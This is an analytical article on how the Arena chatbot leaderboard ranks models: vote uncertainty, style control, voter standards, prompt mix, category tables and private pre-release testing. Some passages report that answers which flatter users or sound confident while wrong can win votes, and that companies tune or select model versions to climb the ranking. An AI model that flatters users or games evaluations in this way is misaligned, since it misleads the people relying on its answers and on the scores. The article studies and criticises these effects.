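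Twelve models were clearly ahead of MAI-1-preview at its debut, and an unknown number of others might also have been ahead. Under the same rule, Muse Spark 1.2 would have ranked seventh in November 2026.

Microsoft's announcement did not give the model's score or number of votes, and neither did Çelebi or Cleary. The closest available score in time comes from an October 2025 LMArena table limited to hard prompts, where the model scored 1,401 ±8 from 6,126 votes. Its overall score in Cherry Studio's later copy was 1,391 ±5, from 18,134 votes. The margin of error at the model's debut was probably wider than both. Muse Spark 1.2, for example, had a margin of ±10 points at 3,240 votes.

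### What readers could conclude that day

Thirteenth place showed that Microsoft could train a chatbot whose answers held up well in blind comparisons, with only a dozen models clearly ahead. Microsoft had said that MAI-1-preview was for everyday queries, and the rank was useful evidence about that purpose. Arena now introduces its text table with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?"

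Several other conclusions did not follow:

- Readers could not conclude that exactly twelve models were better. Others might have been better too, but without enough votes to show it.
- They could not conclude that Microsoft was thirteenth among AI companies. With models from at least four companies ahead, it could have been as high as fifth.
- They could not tell how far behind the model was. If its later score of 1,391 is set against the 1,451 that led the table in October 2025, the leader would win roughly 59% of their battles. This comparison assumes that the scale did not shift between the two tables.
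- They could not conclude that Microsoft had found a more efficient way to train models. Cleary called the model competitive despite a small training run, and contrasted its 15,000 chips with about 200,000 for xAI's Grok. But a chip count doesn't include how long the chips ran.
- They could not conclude that Copilot was now the thirteenth-best assistant, because Microsoft planned to use the model for only some of its text tasks.
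- They had no direct evidence about the hardest tasks, safety or business use.

Readers also had little other evidence about MAI-1-preview. Cleary noted that Microsoft had published no benchmark results and that the site assigned models at random, so most people who wanted to test the model might never get the chance.

### What became of the model and its successors

By 17 October 2025, seven weeks after its debut, MAI-1-preview had fallen to 37th. Under the old rule, 36 models were therefore clearly ahead of it. According to Arena's changelog, at most 19 of them had joined the text table since 28 August, so at least 17 were older models. Only twelve models had been clearly ahead at the debut, so new competition explains only part of the fall. The most likely other causes are a lower score and a narrower interval, since more votes would have separated MAI-1-preview from models it had been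 tied with.

LMArena introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025, three weeks after Microsoft's announcement. When a model moves from anonymous testing to public release, the label stays on its score until enough new votes come in. The label would have suited many of the ranks quoted in news reports, because reporters tend to write about a model on the day it appears.

Cherry Studio's later copy of the table listed MAI-1-preview in 73rd place, with a rank spread of 63 to 86. By 18 November 2026 the model was gone from Arena's table, which listed no model under Microsoft's name in the first 316 places. A score of 1,391 would have put it in about 180th place on that date.

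Microsoft's next major text model, MAI-Thinking-1, arrived in 2026. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a medium-sized reasoning model, available at first only in a private preview. Microsoft had published its own test results, but no independent evaluations had appeared when the article came out. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 95.6% and behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.8%. It trailed models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on graduate-level science and on multi-step programming tasks.

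The company still publicizes its Arena ranks. Its first image generator, MAI-Image-1, was ninth on LMArena's text-to-image table in October 2025. In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that this successor had gained 79 points over the previous version. By the usual formula, the new version should win about 61% of battles against the old one.

Microsoft's goal for its models as a whole is more ambitious than a high rank. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) that it aimed to reach the state of the art in text, images and audio by 2027.

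## What voters reward

A vote on Arena records which answer someone preferred, but not why. Two people can vote the same way for reasons that imply different things about a model. One may have spotted an error in the losing answer, while another may just have liked the winner's headings.

Most reasons for preferring an answer fall under correctness, usefulness, presentation or agreeableness. A correct answer has accurate facts, sound reasoning or working code. A useful one suits what the voter already knows and what she needs it for. Presentation covers length, layout and tone. An agreeable answer tells her what she would like to hear, for example that her essay is good. A voter may weigh all of these at once, but Arena's four buttons don't let her indicate which one decided her vote.

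### What a voter can check

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, publicized a battle in which a wrong answer beat a correct one. The wrong answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the correct answer explained that their volumes differ. Surge believes the wrong answer won because it looked more confident.

A voter could have caught this mistake without knowing anything about baking. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much. In Surge's other example, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it on arriving in Oz. A voter could catch that error only by remembering the film or looking it up.

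A voter who lacks the relevant knowledge can still see whether an answer addresses her question, keeps to her word limit and avoids contradicting itself, and she can run any code it contains. Seeing two answers side by side also helps, because if they disagree about a fact, at least one must be wrong. But unless she checks, she has little to go on except how each answer reads when deciding which to believe. If both answers make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

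Many voters probably don't already know the answers to their questions. When Fradkin and colleagues had a language model sort the English prompts in their sample by topic, 38% were requests for information, and people mostly ask for information they don't have.

### How much accuracy counts

Fradkin and colleagues also measured how much accuracy affects votes. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, grade the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. When the two answers in a battle had different grades, the higher-graded one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When the grades fell into different bands (low, middle or high), it won 64% of the time.

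These figures probably understate how well voters do, because the grader also makes mistakes. A second grader, Claude Opus 4.8, put answers in the same band as the first 81% of the time. In battles where both graders rated one answer more accurate than the other, they disagreed about which one 16% of the time.

The researchers then estimated the separate effects of accuracy, the model's identity and thirteen features of style and tone. The table shows each effect for a user with average tastes and an average prompt, when two answers differ only in that respect.

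| How the first answer differs from the second | Expected win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy grade of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy grade of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Longer by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation | 60% |
| Includes a table | 54% |
| Includes emoji | 52% |
| Positive tone | 51% |
| Tentative hedging | 48% |

Serious errors lose an answer more votes than anything else in the table, and an answer graded 0 almost never wins. Small errors have much less effect. Under the grading rules, an answer graded 6 or 7 can contain a minor error or an unsupported claim, and one standard deviation of extra length more than makes up for the difference between a 7 and a 10.

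The same estimates can be used to predict how often a polished answer with an error would beat a perfect but plainer one. If the polished answer is one standard deviation longer and includes a table, it should win about 53% of the time with a minor error (a grade of 6) and about a third of the time with a serious error (a grade of 3).

In this sample, from 2024 and 2025, 40% of answers had a perfect accuracy grade. If newer models make fewer serious errors, presentation and personal taste probably decide more of the battles between leading models. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model, so it takes many votes to learn which model is more accurate.

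Agreeableness is harder to measure. The positive-tone result suggests that cheerfulness alone wins few votes, but an answer can endorse a user's mistaken opinion in neutral language. Arena has published a "sentiment control" to examine whether emotionally expressive answers rank higher, but this also concerns tone. Neither measure shows how often voters reward an answer for agreeing with them.

### How style control works

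Arena adjusts for some aspects of presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced the method to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected.

The method starts by counting four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), its headers, its passages in bold and its lists. For each feature, it then calculates the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

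(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 40 and 20, but the formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second, where one answer is twice as long as the other. A final step rescales the four features so that their effects are comparable.

These differences become four extra columns in the Bradley–Terry regression. If z₁ to z₄ are the rescaled differences and w₁ to w₄ are their weights, the formula becomes

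P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄))

The regression estimates the weights and the models' strengths together. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If models win more often when their answers are longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

LMSYS reported weights of 0.249 for length (about 43 points on the arena scale), 0.031 for lists (about 5 points), 0.024 for headers (about 4 points) and 0.019 for bold text (about 3 points). If the weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival should win 56% of the time when the models are equally strong.

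Length therefore mattered far more than formatting. When the team left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so this regression attributed some of the effect of length to lists.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against a rival, and its answers are always one unit longer. Without style control, it leads by 70 points. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves a lead of 27, which predicts a 54% win rate for answers of equal length.

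A gap between two models' style-controlled scores thus predicts how often one would beat the other if their answers had the same length and formatting. Arena's standard text table uses style control, so the win rates calculated earlier from the table of 18 November 2026 apply only under that condition. In actual battles, the models' usual styles also affect which one wins.

### Rankings with and without style control

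The August 2024 analysis ranked the models from the same votes with and without the adjustment. Models could share a place at the time.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

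After adjustment for length and formatting, the leader kept its place, but three models that had tied for 6th ended up ranked between 4th and 18th. Both small models fell, and both Claude models rose. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, which suggests that its plain layout had lost it votes. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

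Style still makes a large difference to Arena rankings in 2026. The table below compares an Arena text ranking of 27 October, without style control, with the style-controlled ranking of 18 November. Each model in the table had almost the same number of votes in both rankings, so new votes can explain little of the change.

| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (identified by maker and price) | 42nd, 1,458 | 90th, 1,445 |
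| An OpenAI model with about 34,000 votes | 170th, 1,389 | 80th, 1,450 |

Without style control, the Google model leads the OpenAI model by 69 points and should win 60% of battles between them. With style control, the OpenAI model leads by 5 points, which is practically even. People who plan to use a chatbot without customizing it have reason to look at the first comparison, since they will read answers in the model's usual style. The second is more useful to a company that will dictate the length and format of every answer.

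The changes are usually smaller near the top. Muse Spark 1.2, the Meta model ranked 13th on 18 November, was 17th in the October table without style control.

### What the adjustment leaves in

Style control can remove some of a real difference in quality. LMSYS warned that its analysis was only observational and gave the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. The regression then attributes some of the improvement to length, which disadvantages models that write more because they explain more. The team hoped to run randomized trials to measure how much length and formatting matter on their own.

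Arena's style adjustment can also remove too little of style's effect on votes, because its original four features don't include tone, apparent confidence, emoji or tables. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, since a voter may favor whichever answer appears first.

The adjustment for length and layout also applies an average weight, even though the effect of these features varies between people and prompts. Fradkin and colleagues found that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time on an average prompt, but 66% on a type of prompt where voters favor length more. The adjustment also cannot make up for gaps in voters' knowledge, because they still have to notice when two answers with the same length and layout differ in accuracy.

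Style-control weights from one kind of task may not suit another. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that style affected votes differently in its search leaderboard, where models look things up on the web, than in ordinary chat. It made the version without style control the default for search while it studied the effect, but gave no figures. In chat, LMArena (2025) found the weights fairly stable over time in an analysis of votes from April to July 2025. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its description of its leaderboard archive.

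### Who votes

There is little public evidence about who Arena's voters are. Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users in 2026, and its FAQ lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users" among them but gives no figures for each group. LMArena counted more than 100 languages in the 2025 data, with slightly more than half of the prompts in English.

In the 2023–24 log that Chen and colleagues analyzed, the most active 1% of voter identifiers accounted for 22% of votes on unchanged models. The identifiers come from network addresses, so many people at a university can share one, and a person who votes from both home and work can have more than one.

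The dataset LMArena released in 2025 includes each conversation and vote but not the voter's age, job or expertise, so researchers can't use it to check directly whether people vote differently on subjects they know well. A medical question might come from a nurse or a worried parent, and their votes count the same in the ranking.

### Rising standards

Voters' standards have also changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for this rise in a November 2026 study.

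To rule out changes in the models, they used only dated versions that companies promise not to alter and models with published, fixed weights. This left 106 models in 2,231 pairings. For each pairing, they compared later votes with earlier ones. Fourteen pairings had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. Rejections increased in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

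Harder questions didn't explain the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Changes to the website didn't explain it either. The trend also appeared within individual voters. Among the 24,508 identifiers that the researchers could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month.

Newcomers also became harsher over time. For each month later that voters arrived, they were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. They may have formed their expectations by using AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually.

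Models improved quickly over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers slightly more often, in 20.6% of all battles in August 2024 compared with 19.4% in May 2023.

The study can't distinguish higher expectations from closer reading, and it has no record of which other AI systems the voters had used. Its data end in August 2024, so standards may have risen faster or slower since then.

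Rising standards can affect the scores even when preferences stay the same. Arena's tables suggest that a "both are bad" vote counts as a tie, which pulls two models' scores together. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 70% of votes pick a winner, its lead is about 83 points, but if only 56% do, the lead shrinks to 66. A fall from 70% to 56% is about what Chen and colleagues' trend implies for January to mid-August 2024.

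### How far users' preferences differ

Voters also disagree with one another. A November 2026 study by Fradkin and colleagues used English-language battles from June–August 2024 and April–July 2025, covering 105 models. Their statistical model uses all the votes to estimate how widely users vary in the weight they put on accuracy, length, tables and other features.

Users differed most over links, emoji and tables. The average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, but 42% preferred the same answer without one. About 46% disliked emoji. Users differed less over length, and only 9% preferred shorter answers.

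The study also estimates that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy as the grader judged it, while a quarter give it at least 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without it, an estimate in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well. Grading errors may account for some of the apparent indifference to accuracy.

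These differences are large enough to change which model suits a person best. In a simulation with ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best choice for the average user but not for 53% of individual users. The simulation assumes that each person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. However, the study treats every battle as if it came from a new person, so some of the estimated variation may come from the same person wanting different things on different days.

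Users may get much of the benefit by asking for the style they like. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their model predicts that that user would prefer the resulting answer to Gemini's usual one 68% of the time. This win rate corresponds to about 131 points on the arena scale, four times the gap between first and thirteenth place in November 2026.

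No real users voted on these customized answers. Links accounted for 42% of the predicted gain, and some of the added links may not work. Still, the result suggests that a few words about format can matter more to a user than choosing a model ranked a dozen places higher.

### Does Arena reward surface over substance?

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and then click on their favorite. It says the easiest way to climb the leaderboard is therefore to give long responses with bold headers, bullet points and emoji, and it cites a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the leaderboard as the predictable result. Surge also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human evaluation, so it stands to gain if AI companies stop relying on Arena's unpaid voters.

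The 52% figure is hard to interpret because Surge does not explain how it chose the votes or what counted as disagreement. If its reviewers could choose any of the four verdicts, their 48% agreement with the voters is higher than the 29% or so expected from two people choosing at random in the proportions that Fradkin and colleagues found on Arena. But if the reviewers looked only at votes with a winner and always picked a winner themselves, 48% agreement is no better than chance.

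Other evidence supports part of Surge AI's case. Longer answers win more votes, and less accurate answers often beat more accurate ones. But emoji have little effect on average, and a serious error loses an answer more votes than extra length gains. Surge gives no timings to support its claim about two-second votes.

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, so Surge's further claim that Arena has no quality control is no longer true, and may never have been. This filter should catch people who click arbitrarily, but it would not catch a conscientious voter who believes a false answer.

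More broadly, Arena defends its rankings by saying that it sets out to measure preferences. LMArena introduced the leaderboard as a way to show "which AI models people genuinely prefer", and said that users' feedback can reveal qualities such as helpful phrasing and a human tone. In its FAQ, Arena adds that good evaluation should reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". This argument is strong for usefulness, since someone who needs a letter to her landlord is well placed to judge which draft suits her. It is much weaker for questions of fact, because wanting to know whether two drugs interact doesn't help anyone recognize the right answer.

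Arena's founders reported in 2024 that crowd votes agreed with expert votes. This is better evidence than Surge's two examples, and it counts against the idea that voters choose carelessly. But their paper covers the site only up to January 2024, when models' errors were probably easier to spot. As models improve and their mistakes become subtler, voters without expert knowledge may agree with experts less often.

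## How the mix of prompts changes the order

Arena's ranking calculation corrects for how often each model appears, but not for how often people ask each kind of question. If more users ask coding questions, coding counts for more. The overall rank is therefore an average across tasks, weighted by how often users ask about each one.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B on everyday requests, but only 40% on coding prompts. The table shows the result of 100 battles without ties under two prompt mixes.

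| Share of coding prompts | A's wins on everyday requests | A's wins on coding | A's total | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 54 | 28 points |
| 60% | 24 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 48 | −14 points |

A ranks first under the first mix and B under the second, even though neither model has changed and voters judge the same way. The 42-point swing is larger than the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on Text Arena's table of 22 November 2026. The order can reverse like this only if each model is better on one of the two kinds of prompt.

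The 30% in the example is close to the real figure. According to *Who Defines "Best"?*, about 30% of the prompts in 135,634 Arena battles from April to July 2025 were about programming and software.

### How Arena sorts prompts

Arena also publishes category rankings, which apply the usual calculation to only some of the votes. Language models do much of the sorting into categories. For the "hard" category, a model checks each prompt against seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and domain knowledge, and the prompt qualifies if it meets at least six. Arena found that about 20% of prompts qualified when the category opened in May 2024, and by November 2025 the share was about a third.

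That month, LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* introduced a stricter category, Arena Expert, which covers only 5.5% of prompts. A DeepSeek model judges whether each prompt shows the reasoning and framing of an expert in the field. Most expert prompts also count as hard, but one about how Kakutani's fixed-point theorem helps prove that Nash equilibria exist did not. A question about removing algae from an aquarium counted as hard but not expert.

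Arena's help page describes the prompts in its expert category as "created by expert contributors", but the classifier sorts prompts by their text alone, without information about who wrote them. If a student pastes in a question from an advanced textbook, the classifier may put it in the expert category, and the vote would then reflect a student's knowledge.

A second classifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns prompts to 23 occupational fields adapted from a US government list of jobs. A prompt can belong to several fields or none. The largest fields in November 2025 were software and IT (about 28% of prompts), writing and language (25%) and science (17%). Eight fields have their own leaderboards. Arena also sorts battles by language and by whether the conversation had more than one turn.

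Arena can change a ranking without any new votes by changing which prompts count toward it. In October 2025, it removed prompts from its coding category that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks, and applied the new rule to old votes as well. Since July 2025, it has also limited how many copies of the most frequent prompts count across the whole leaderboard, which removes about a tenth of all votes. Users favor certain test questions, and the 2025 data contain 205 versions of "How many r's are there in strawberry?"

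### The same models in different tables

On 22 November 2026, Arena's software and IT ranking was based on 3.1 million votes, a third of the total. The next table compares some models' places in that ranking with their places in the overall ranking.

| Model | Overall | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1st | 1st |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort (Anthropic) | 5th | 9th |
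| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort (Anthropic) | 10th | 5th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without high effort (Anthropic) | 13th | 8th |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 15th | 12th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95th | 132nd |
| Kimi K2.5 Instant (Moonshot) | 121st | 82nd |

Near the top, changes in order between the overall and software rankings mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by six points overall and trails it by six on software, so the higher-scoring model should win only 51% of their battles in either ranking. The differences are larger further down, where Gemini 2.5 Pro is 26 places above Kimi K2.5 Instant overall but 50 places below it on software.

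Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranks 13th in Arena's software table but is outside the top 15 overall. Its scores of 1,529 on software and 1,481 overall can't be compared directly, because Arena calculates each table separately. The top model's score is also 22 points higher in the software table. MiMo's distance from the leader shows its relative strength in software, where it trails by 20 points, compared with 46 overall.

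Expert prompts can separate models that look equal overall. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared scores on general and expert prompts, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465, which implies an almost even contest. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440, so Claude should win 65% of the time.

The exact size of that 105-point gap is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.5 had joined the text leaderboard only five days before the cutoff. The analysis gives no margins of error. The widest margin among the top 30 models on the November expert table was ±36 points. If both scores were that uncertain, the gap would have a margin of about ±51 points, so Claude's advantage is probably real but could be much smaller.

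LMArena also checked whether expert prompts separate models better in general. Small samples spread scores out by chance, so it drew 20 random samples from all prompts and from hard prompts, each with as many votes as the expert category. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on average in the samples from all prompts, 66 in the samples from hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. At those spreads, the first-placed model should beat the thirtieth 58% of the time overall and 62% of the time on expert prompts. A wider spread means voters agree more about which answer is better, although they could still agree on a wrong one.

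The choice of category can matter even within one field. LMArena found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highly on medicine and healthcare but had the largest drop in score between hard and expert prompts. The medicine table mixes simple health questions with specialist ones, so a high rank there may be weak evidence of how well a model handles the specialist ones.

*Who Defines "Best"?* measured how much model rankings change across 53 topics. A language model summarized each prompt, and the researchers grouped similar summaries into topics and corrected the groups by hand. They compared each topic's ranking with the overall ranking, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

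| Topic | Correlation with overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | Above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

The lower figures are partly due to chance, because a topic with few votes gives a less reliable order. But some changes are large. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

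A ranking based only on mathematics prompts is more relevant to someone with mathematical problems, but it still measures which answers voters prefer, and those aren't always the correct ones. The researchers had two AI models grade the answers to problems with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the graders agreed. In 23% of these, exactly one answer was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

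### Wider margins in smaller categories

A table that covers only one type of prompt uses fewer votes, so its scores are less certain. Expert prompts are 5.5% of the total, which makes a typical model's confidence interval about four times as wide as in the overall table. In LMArena's expert ranking of November 2025, the first-placed model scored 1,501 ±26, and seven other models' intervals overlapped with its interval, so its true rank might have been as low as eighth.

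New models have the widest intervals because they have had little time to receive votes. The examples below come from three Text Arena category tables.

| Table | Model's place | Votes | Margin | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category, late 2026 | 1st (Google) | 605 | ±25 | 1 to 3 |
| The same category | 53rd (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 572 | ±25 | 9 to 110 |
| Hard prompts, late 2026 | 15th (Xiaomi) | 927 | ±19 | 1 to 62 |
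| A small category, December 2025 | 1st (xAI) | 377 | ±33 | 1 to 23 |

In the first of these tables, Arena gives the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro the same margin of error, 25 points in either direction, but very different rank spreads. The leader is far enough ahead that only two models might be above it. Kimi is in the middle of the table, where scores are so close together that the margin covers about a hundred places. Kimi ranked 14th for software on 22 November, but this doesn't show that it is better at software than at the prompts in this category, because it could also be 14th here.

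Arena's hard-prompts table has the same problem despite covering about a third of all prompts. The Xiaomi model in 15th place had so few votes that it could have been first. An older Anthropic model in 122nd place had 41,811 votes and a margin of error of only 4 points. Category tables are therefore less reliable for new releases, which attract the most attention, than for models that have been available for a while.

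### The change of May 2026

Until May 2026, every vote in the text ranking came from someone who had chosen to compare two anonymous models. Arena then began counting votes from the direct chats that it had been turning into battles since March. Over the following month, it also added the votes those chats had produced from March to May, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

Arena gained many more votes per day, so new models' ranks settle sooner. The new battles also moved the prompt mix towards long queries, hard prompts, coding and requests with detailed instructions. A model that handles these prompts well could gain points after May without improving.

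Arena corrects for the two biases in these battles, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier turns, by adding two columns to the Bradley–Terry regression. In its simplest form, and leaving out the style columns, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + p·d + q·s))

where A is the model on the left. The value of d is 1 if the battle began as a direct chat and 0 if it did not. The value of s is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier model, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates p, the advantage of being on the left in a direct chat, and q, the advantage of sharing a company with the earlier model. The strengths a and b then predict results without either advantage. The changelog doesn't say how large the two advantages were.

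The company correction could remove some real quality along with the bias. People may take their coding problems to a company whose models are good at code, and another model from that company may then win because it is better at the task. The regression would count part of that win as favoritism.

Neither correction undoes the change in the prompt mix, which affects some models more than others. Models that left the site before March 2026 have scores based entirely on the old mix, while newer models get more of the long and difficult prompts. Ties pull scores together, and direct-chat battles have none, so adding these battles should also widen the gaps between models somewhat. Differences between scores from before and after May 2026 therefore reflect changes in the votes as well as in the models.

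Whether the new mix is better depends on its purpose. Direct chats are probably closer to ordinary use, since people start them to get something done rather than to compare models. But a ranking described as a test of "everyday chat" now gives more weight to work that many everyday users never do.

### Letting users set the weights

If no single mix suits everyone, a leaderboard could let each reader choose her own. *Who Defines "Best"?*, from April 2026, describes a prototype that does this with Arena's 2025 votes. A user selects topics, gives some extra weight and sees the models reordered by their win rates on those topics. She can also open a topic to read its prompts.

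The researchers gave the prototype to ten people with experience of AI work, including engineers, a credit analyst and a university lecturer. In 45-minute sessions, each chose the most suitable of ten models for a task such as customer service or tutoring. One participant had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they cared about. Another, choosing a model for mathematics lessons, excluded topics too advanced for the students. A third ignored a Kimi model's 100% win rate in one topic because it was based on so few battles.

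These participants used the rankings sensibly, but the study didn't test whether they chose better models as a result. All had professional or academic experience with AI, and a less experienced user might have trusted the 100% win rate. The researchers warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organization's biases. The same controls would let a company look for a mix that puts its own model first.

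Another approach is to predict a ranking for each prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), Frick, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and estimate every model's Bradley–Terry strength on it. The method learns from votes on other prompts, so it can rank models on a new prompt without splitting the data into ever smaller tables. But the ranking is a prediction, and the user has to trust the model that made it.

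In February 2026, Arena released Max, a router that sends each prompt to the model it estimates to be most capable of answering it. Such a service would be of little use if the top model on the overall list were the best choice for every prompt.

### Representative of whom?

Arena's main defense of its broad mix is that real people wrote the prompts for their own reasons. LMArena describes the leaderboard as based on "how people actually use AI", and says that around 70% of each month's prompts are new. The designer of a fixed test probably wouldn't think to ask about aquarium algae, and a model trained to pass known exams may answer such a question badly. For a company building a general chatbot, this variety is an advantage over a curated test.

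More votes make Arena's scores more precise, but they make the ranking more representative only if they come from people or tasks that were underrepresented. If developers send 30% of the prompts, their prompts will still have a 30% weight after ten times as many votes from the same mix of users. Arena's FAQ is therefore too general when it says that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative".

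The mix also includes requests that people send only to try out the site. The 2025 data contained over 1,000 prompts that were just a greeting, such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these battles, although the answers often barely differed. Those votes are authentic, but they provide almost no evidence about which model is more useful.

Arena's occupational categories cannot show whether its voters resemble the wider workforce, because the categories are based on what people asked about, not their jobs. Scale Labs, part of Arena's rival Scale AI, took its own users' job titles from their résumés and analyzed 583,043 prompts from ordinary chats. Scale's users are not a cross-section of the public either, but Scale Labs found that people in different professions use language models differently, so a change in who visits a site could change its mix of prompts and therefore its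 ranking.

On political questions, a model's rank may also depend on the voters' own views. *Who Defines "Best"?* found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell 16 places when only prompts about political or historical disputes counted. Kimi K2 also took one side in such disputes more often than any other model, although the sample was small. Across all models, one-sided answers won 54% of 81 battles against balanced ones, but that is too few battles to show a preference.

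Curated tests have the same problem, because their designers also have to choose a mix of prompts. OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on professional tasks, balances occupations. LMArena tried something similar by recalculating its ranking with equal weight for each of the eight largest fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in that ranking but fourth on expert prompts, behind three Claude entries. Equal weights are no more neutral than the weights set by what users ask, because they count legal questions as heavily as software questions regardless of the demand for each.

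Crowd votes and curated tests can still produce similar rankings. LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval's results for five models. When the comparison used the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1, the only difference in order was that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and they were only four points apart on Arena. Five models are too few to show that crowd votes can replace a curated test, but the similarity suggests that the choice of prompts may matter as much as the choice between votes and expert graders.

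Arena's overall mix of prompts best represents people who visit a free website to try out chatbots, many of them developers. The overall rank is a reasonable guide for anyone whose requests resemble theirs. Someone who mostly needs help with spreadsheets would do better to start with the data-processing results, where the order of models differed most from the overall ranking.

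## Private testing and training for the leaderboard

AI companies can learn what Arena's voters ask and which answers they prefer, and use that knowledge before a model reaches the leaderboard. A company can test several unreleased versions under codenames and release the one that scores best. It can also train a model on conversations from the site. Either method can raise a model's rank without making the model more useful outside Arena, though both can also lead to real improvements.

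### Why the best of many tests is too high

If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,490, their measured scores will still differ because different voters judge each version on different prompts. The standard error is the typical size of this random error, and it is about half the ± margin that Arena prints beside a score. At around 3,200 votes, the margin is about 10 points, so the standard error is about 5.

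Although any one version's score is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest of the 27 is almost certainly too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, it exceeds the true score by an average of two standard errors.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8 |
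| 27 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 11 |

The company would therefore publish a score of about 1,500 for a model whose true score is 1,490. A rival that tested just one model, with a slightly better true score of 1,495, would usually rank lower. A ten-point difference changes the expected result of only one or two battles in 100, but around thirteenth place on Text Arena it can move a model nine places or more.

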